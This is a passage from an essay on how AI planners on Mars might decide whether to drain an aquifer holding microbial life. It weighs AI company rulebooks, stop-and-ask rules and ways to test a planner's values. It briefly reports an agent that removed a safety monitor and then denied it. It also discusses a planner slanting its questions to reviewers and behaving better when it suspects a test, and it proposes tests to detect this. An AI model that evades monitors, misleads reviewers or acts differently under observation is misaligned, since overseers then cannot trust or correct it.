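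OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the ranking of instructions basically unchanged, but the rule on side effects had moved from the unbreakable level to one that users can explicitly override. He regretted the move but reports an AI model's opinion that it made no practical difference.

A blanket order given early on by the agencies could make a difference. "Don't worry about side effects at the drill sites" is harmless while everyone believes that Mars is lifeless, but it would still be in force when cells were found. The new edition has a partial remedy. The model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection, so a good planner would probably query the old order.

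The 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering foreseeable consequences. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following professional norms.

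It is unclear whether a bacterium counts as one of "those affected". Professional norms would protect the cells better, since planetary scientists sterilise their drills and would report a discovery like this at once. But the planner would then also adopt the gaps in the profession's rules, including the lack of any protection after the first search for life.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a fair worry about the aquifer, where the agencies' intentions may conflict with considerations of harm and care. One worked example in which a rare ecosystem blocks something useful would probably help a planner more than a sixth value.

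### Judgement and control

Anthropic relies more on judgement in its constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its model Claude. It keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially dangerous behaviour, but otherwise prefers broad principles because a model can apply a specific rule badly in a situation nobody anticipated. For example, a rule to sterilise all water before use is sensible for a Martian town, but a planner that followed it could kill the last of the planet's native life.

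The drawback is that the agencies could not be sure what the planner would do. Anthropic accepts that rules can make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test. It also describes Claude in words normally used for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom". The difficulty with virtue ethics therefore returns, because two wise planners could disagree about whether to pump.

Microsoft's draft code is mainly about control. The company published it on 14 September for its in-house models, and its core idea is that people matter more than AI (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page code should guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

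A planner that accepted Kelly Smith's theory might put the cooling of its own computers ahead of the settlers' drinking water, but one that followed this ranking could not. The ranking doesn't help in a conflict between people and microbes, where the emphasis on human control matters more because it implies that the planner should hand the decision to people.

This guidance works only as well as the training behind it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

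### When to stop and ask

The 2025 Spec suggests that before a long task, the model and the user agree on what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The agencies could easily write "pause if you find life" into such an agreement. That would be a poor trigger by itself, because the drill would already be in the brine and could have contaminated it.

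| What makes the planner stop | When it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It detects living cells | After the drill has broken through | The drill may have contaminated the water, and the tests may miss unfamiliar life |
| Its next step is irreversible | Before nearly everything | Burning a litre of fuel is irreversible too |
| It is about to enter liquid water | Before the drill breaks through | Its maps may not show where the water is |
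| Its instructions have two plausible readings that disagree | As soon as it notices the conflict | It has to consider a reading on which the cells matter |

The agencies would do best to combine some of these approaches. The planner could stop before entering any liquid water and before doing anything that might wipe out a population of living things. It would need to recognise water and life to do this, but it would not have to judge how much microbes matter.

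People couldn't answer every question well if a cautious designer made the planner ask about every decision. If the planner made 20,000 decisions a day and ten reviewers on Earth checked them in eight-hour shifts, each reviewer would have about 14 seconds per question. If a serious question takes half an hour, they could handle only 160 a day, which is fewer than 1 decision in 100. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get used to approving every request. Reviewers with that habit would approve the one request involving living cells as quickly as the requests about gravel.

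The wording of the question matters too, because the planner writes it. "May I filter organic particulates from the Site 12 supply?" and "May I kill the only known life on Mars to save 10% on water?" could describe the same plan. The reviewers would need the drilling data and enough time to look for what the summary had left out. They would also need some assurance that the planner was honest. Constantin mentions that OpenAI had recently disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A planner that behaved like that could satisfy a stop-and-ask rule on paper while withholding the facts from everyone on Earth.

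Finally, the planner needs a rule for when nobody answers. The 2025 Spec requires every agreement to include a timer, after which the model stops work until someone confirms a new agreement. That rule would work well for the drills, but people would die if it shut off the oxygen supply. The agencies would have to list the systems that must keep running, and they should leave the aquifer pumps off the list until a town actually depended on them.

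### How distance changes the rule

A radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, a delay that hardly matters for a decision about a biosphere. If people on Earth took six months to decide, their debate would last about 6,000 times as long as the longest round trip for a signal.

Over interstellar distances, most of the wait for an answer is the signal's travel time. Asking people is worthwhile when the chance that they would object, multiplied by the harm of going ahead against their wishes, is greater than the harm of waiting. Suppose wrongly draining an aquifer is as bad as delaying the settlement by 100 years, and people always need six months to decide.

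| Where the planner is | Time until it has an answer | Chance of an objection needed to justify asking |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 0.5 years | 0.5% |
| A moon of Saturn | 0.5 years | 0.5% |
| The nearest star | 9 years | 9% |
| A star 50 light years away | 100.5 years | Never worth asking |

So the same planner, with the same values, would consult people about a slight doubt on Mars but ignore a serious one at a distant star. Its designers might not notice this if they tested it only in the solar system.

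The figures apply if all work stops while the planner waits. If it could build somewhere else in the meantime, so that the loss from waiting was only a tenth as large, the chance of an objection needed to justify asking would fall to 0.05% on Mars, 0.9% at the nearest star and about 10% at 50 light years. A second-best site therefore also protects the cells by reducing the loss from waiting for an answer.

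For the most distant planners, people would have to give their answer before departure. They could decide, for example, that a planner must leave any inhabited water alone unless it receives other instructions from Earth. Protecting the microbes by default seems right, since the organisation that launched the mission may no longer exist by the time the planner finds anything. Gros's probes, which would travel for thousands of years, could follow such a rule. His later version, in which a probe leaves if it detects any life from orbit, already comes close to this.

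However, a standing order can't include what the planner discovers after the order is written. If the planner found something that was neither clearly alive nor clearly dead, the people who wrote "inhabited" would not be there to explain what they meant. Settlers on the spot could decide without the delay, but they would want the water themselves, which could bias their judgement.

### Which people?

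"Ask people on Earth" could mean the agency's mission control, the governments that pay for it, the biologists or everyone alive. Tavares, Buckner and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Exploration and the Role of Planetary Protection in Disrupting Colonial Practices*, argue that all of humanity has a stake. Writing for a survey that sets priorities in American planetary science, they ask for planetary protection policy to include the views of historians, ethicists, philosophers, social scientists and the general public, across different cultures and kinds of knowledge.

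Their argument starts from the history of colonialism. European expansion cut the population of the Americas by 90%, partly through diseases the colonists carried, and destroyed ecosystems on which Indigenous peoples depended. States often worked through private companies, as Britain did with the East India Company. Tavares and colleagues see similar structures in space today, where governments support private missions and seldom punish anyone who breaks the rules. Their example is Beresheet, a privately funded lander that crashed on the Moon and released thousands of tardigrades, tiny and very hardy animals.

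They also think microbes deserve moral consideration, and alien microbes even more. They reject intelligence as a test because racists have long used supposed differences in intelligence to excuse violence, and because alien life may work in ways that people don't recognise at first. They warn against treating Mars as *terra nullius*, land that belongs to nobody, a claim colonial powers used to justify taking inhabited land.

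The comparison doesn't show that microbes have moral status. *Terra nullius* was a lie because people lived on the land and had a claim to it. Sentientists and biocentrists disagree about whether bacteria can have such a claim. The paper argues for considering microbes because they are the foundation of life on Earth, but that argument, like Cockell's point about food chains, doesn't apply to Martian microbes.

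The colonial comparison is a much better argument about who should decide. Colonial companies judged for themselves whether their gains justified the damage, and the people who suffered it had no say. At the aquifer, the agencies and their contractors want the water and also write the planner's instructions. Even someone who thinks bacteria are worthless could object to that arrangement, because the biologists and the public also stand to lose something.

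Consulting people achieves little if they can't change the result. Tavares and colleagues point to the Thirty Meter Telescope on Mauna Kea in Hawaii, where construction began despite opposition from many Native Hawaiians. Protesters had to block the work themselves in 2015 and again in 2019. Tavares and colleagues also note that the Moon is sacred in some cultures, and write that explorers must be ready to change their plans if mining it proves incompatible with respect for those beliefs.

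Giving every group a veto would go too far the other way. If ten groups each had an independent 10% chance of objecting to a plan, at least one would block it about 65% of the time, or about 88% of the time with twenty groups. A veto that covered only inhabited water would be easier to accept, because the settlers could still build over the ice.

Tavares and colleagues want the bodies that already make planetary protection policy to deal with these questions as part of their normal work, early enough to affect mission design. They do not propose a separate ethics board. Dealing with the questions early suits an AI planner well, because the most important choices about the aquifer are which sites the planner may consider and which events make it stop, and these are made before drilling.

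The public might not favour protecting the cells. Persson knew of no large survey on the question, and a useful one would have to mention the added expense and delay. Most people would probably agree that humanity should respect life on Mars, but fewer might agree if it made the settlement 10% more expensive or ten years late. The researchers would also have to try different descriptions, since "bacteria", "native life" and "the first Martians" may get different answers. Interviewing the same people again after they had heard from biologists and would-be settlers would show whether their first answers were considered views or just reactions to a word.

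### What humanity would want if it knew more

A survey measures what people want now, including their mistakes. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming an advanced AI at what people would want under better conditions. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, the system would:

1. Work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be.
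2. Find the points on which these improved wishes agree.
3. Act on those points, and hold back where the wishes conflict.

A settler who wants the brine today might prefer the ice after learning what the cells are and thinking about them for a hundred years. If nearly everyone would come to share that preference, the system would leave the aquifer alone, even if a majority would vote to drain it tomorrow.

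One objection is that this method protects microbes only if humans would come to care about them. A bacterium contributes nothing to the calculation, because it makes no sense to ask what it would want if it knew more. If the improved humans understood the cells perfectly and still felt about them as people do about germs in a sink, the system would drain the aquifer. Someone who believes that a biosphere has value whatever anyone thinks of it would say that humanity had made a mistake, but the method cannot detect such a mistake because human reflection is its only standard.

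Schwitzgebel ties value to what ideal reasoners would agree on, so he would find this less worrying than most defenders of the microbes would. But his reasoners needn't be human, so his account and Yudkowsky's could give opposite answers if other intelligent species would treasure simple life and humans never would.

Defenders of extrapolation can also reply that votes, treaties and company rulebooks have the same limit, since they protect microbes only if people care about them. This is true, but people can hold another vote in 20 years. A system that treated its prediction of humanity's final view as settled would have little reason to wait, and once the aquifer was dry it would be too late to correct a mistake.

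A lot also depends on what the system does when the wishes conflict. Suppose 60% of the improved humans would spare the cells and 40% would use the water. The cells survive if holding back means leaving the water in the ground, but die if it means carrying on with the approved construction plan. Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't settle what counts as holding back on Mars, so the designers would have to, and it would be prudent to choose the option that people can reverse.

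Nobody can carry out the extrapolation today, so in practice a planner would act on its own guess about the result. OpenAI warns against this in the 2026 Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, saying that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" puts its own judgement in place of people's. The model may point out consequences people have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat a prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

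The guess is still useful. A planner could ask itself whether people would be horrified, ten years later, to learn what it had done at Site 12. If that seemed at all likely, it could stop and ask them. A bad guess would then cause a delay, or fail to prevent a harm that some other trigger might catch. The complaint about colonialism still applies, though, because a model's picture of humanity may come mostly from the people who have written the most.

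### What the model itself would choose

A model that used its own judgement would draw on much the same material. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to use human concepts by default, because it was trained largely on human writing. People write about microbes mostly in connection with disease, food and cleaning, and only occasionally with Mars. Whether the drilling report used the word "contaminants" or "life" might affect which of these a planner considered first.

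One simple way for the agencies to find out before launch is to have the model choose between many pairs of outcomes, then calculate from its choices how much it values each one. They might learn, for example, that it would accept a month's delay to save the cells, but not a year's. This takes little effort, but it measures only the model's stated preferences. Engländer and colleagues found that agents often fail to act on useful information they have encountered, so a planner could favour protecting the cells in the test and then overlook them when scheduling the pumps.

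In a better test, the planner would design the whole town in a simulation, where the cells were one detail among thousands. The testers would then change the details.

| What changes | Versions |
|---|---|
| What is in the brine | Nothing; bacteria from an Earth probe; Martian cells related to Earth life; a second genesis; small animals |
| Where else it lives | Nowhere known; one other aquifer; a thousand others |
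| Extra cost of the other site | 1%; 10%; 50%; 100% |
| The report's wording | "Microbial contaminants"; "living cells"; "native life" |
| Where the finding appears | In the summary; on page 40 |
| Whether the planner can ask | Yes, with an answer in six months; yes, in nine years; no |

These versions make 1,080 combinations, though a few are contradictory, such as sterile brine with relatives in a thousand other aquifers. Running each one 50 times would take 54,000 simulations. If the planner spared the aquifer in half of its runs on one combination, the result would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points. That is enough to detect large differences, and the testers could repeat the interesting cases.

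The sterile brine is a control. A planner that avoided the aquifer just as often when nothing lived in it might be avoiding the brine itself rather than protecting life. Testing with Earth bacteria would show whether it protected the Martian cells because they were Martian or would protect any microbe. By varying how much had to be given up to avoid the aquifer, the testers could find the point at which the planner stopped sparing each kind of life, and compare that with how much people had said they were willing to give up.

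The planner might behave better because it suspects a test. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models to treat side effects as real even in a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, but a model that doesn't fully follow the Spec may not follow that part either. The testers should therefore make some runs look like ordinary planning work and others look like tests, and check whether the cells fared better in the runs that looked like tests.

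The wording of the drilling report might matter most. If the planner would pay 20% extra to spare cells described as "native life" but only 2% extra to spare the same cells described as "microbial contaminants", it would have no settled view for the agencies to rely on. Whoever wrote the report would have decided what happened to the cells by choosing how to describe them, probably without knowing it.
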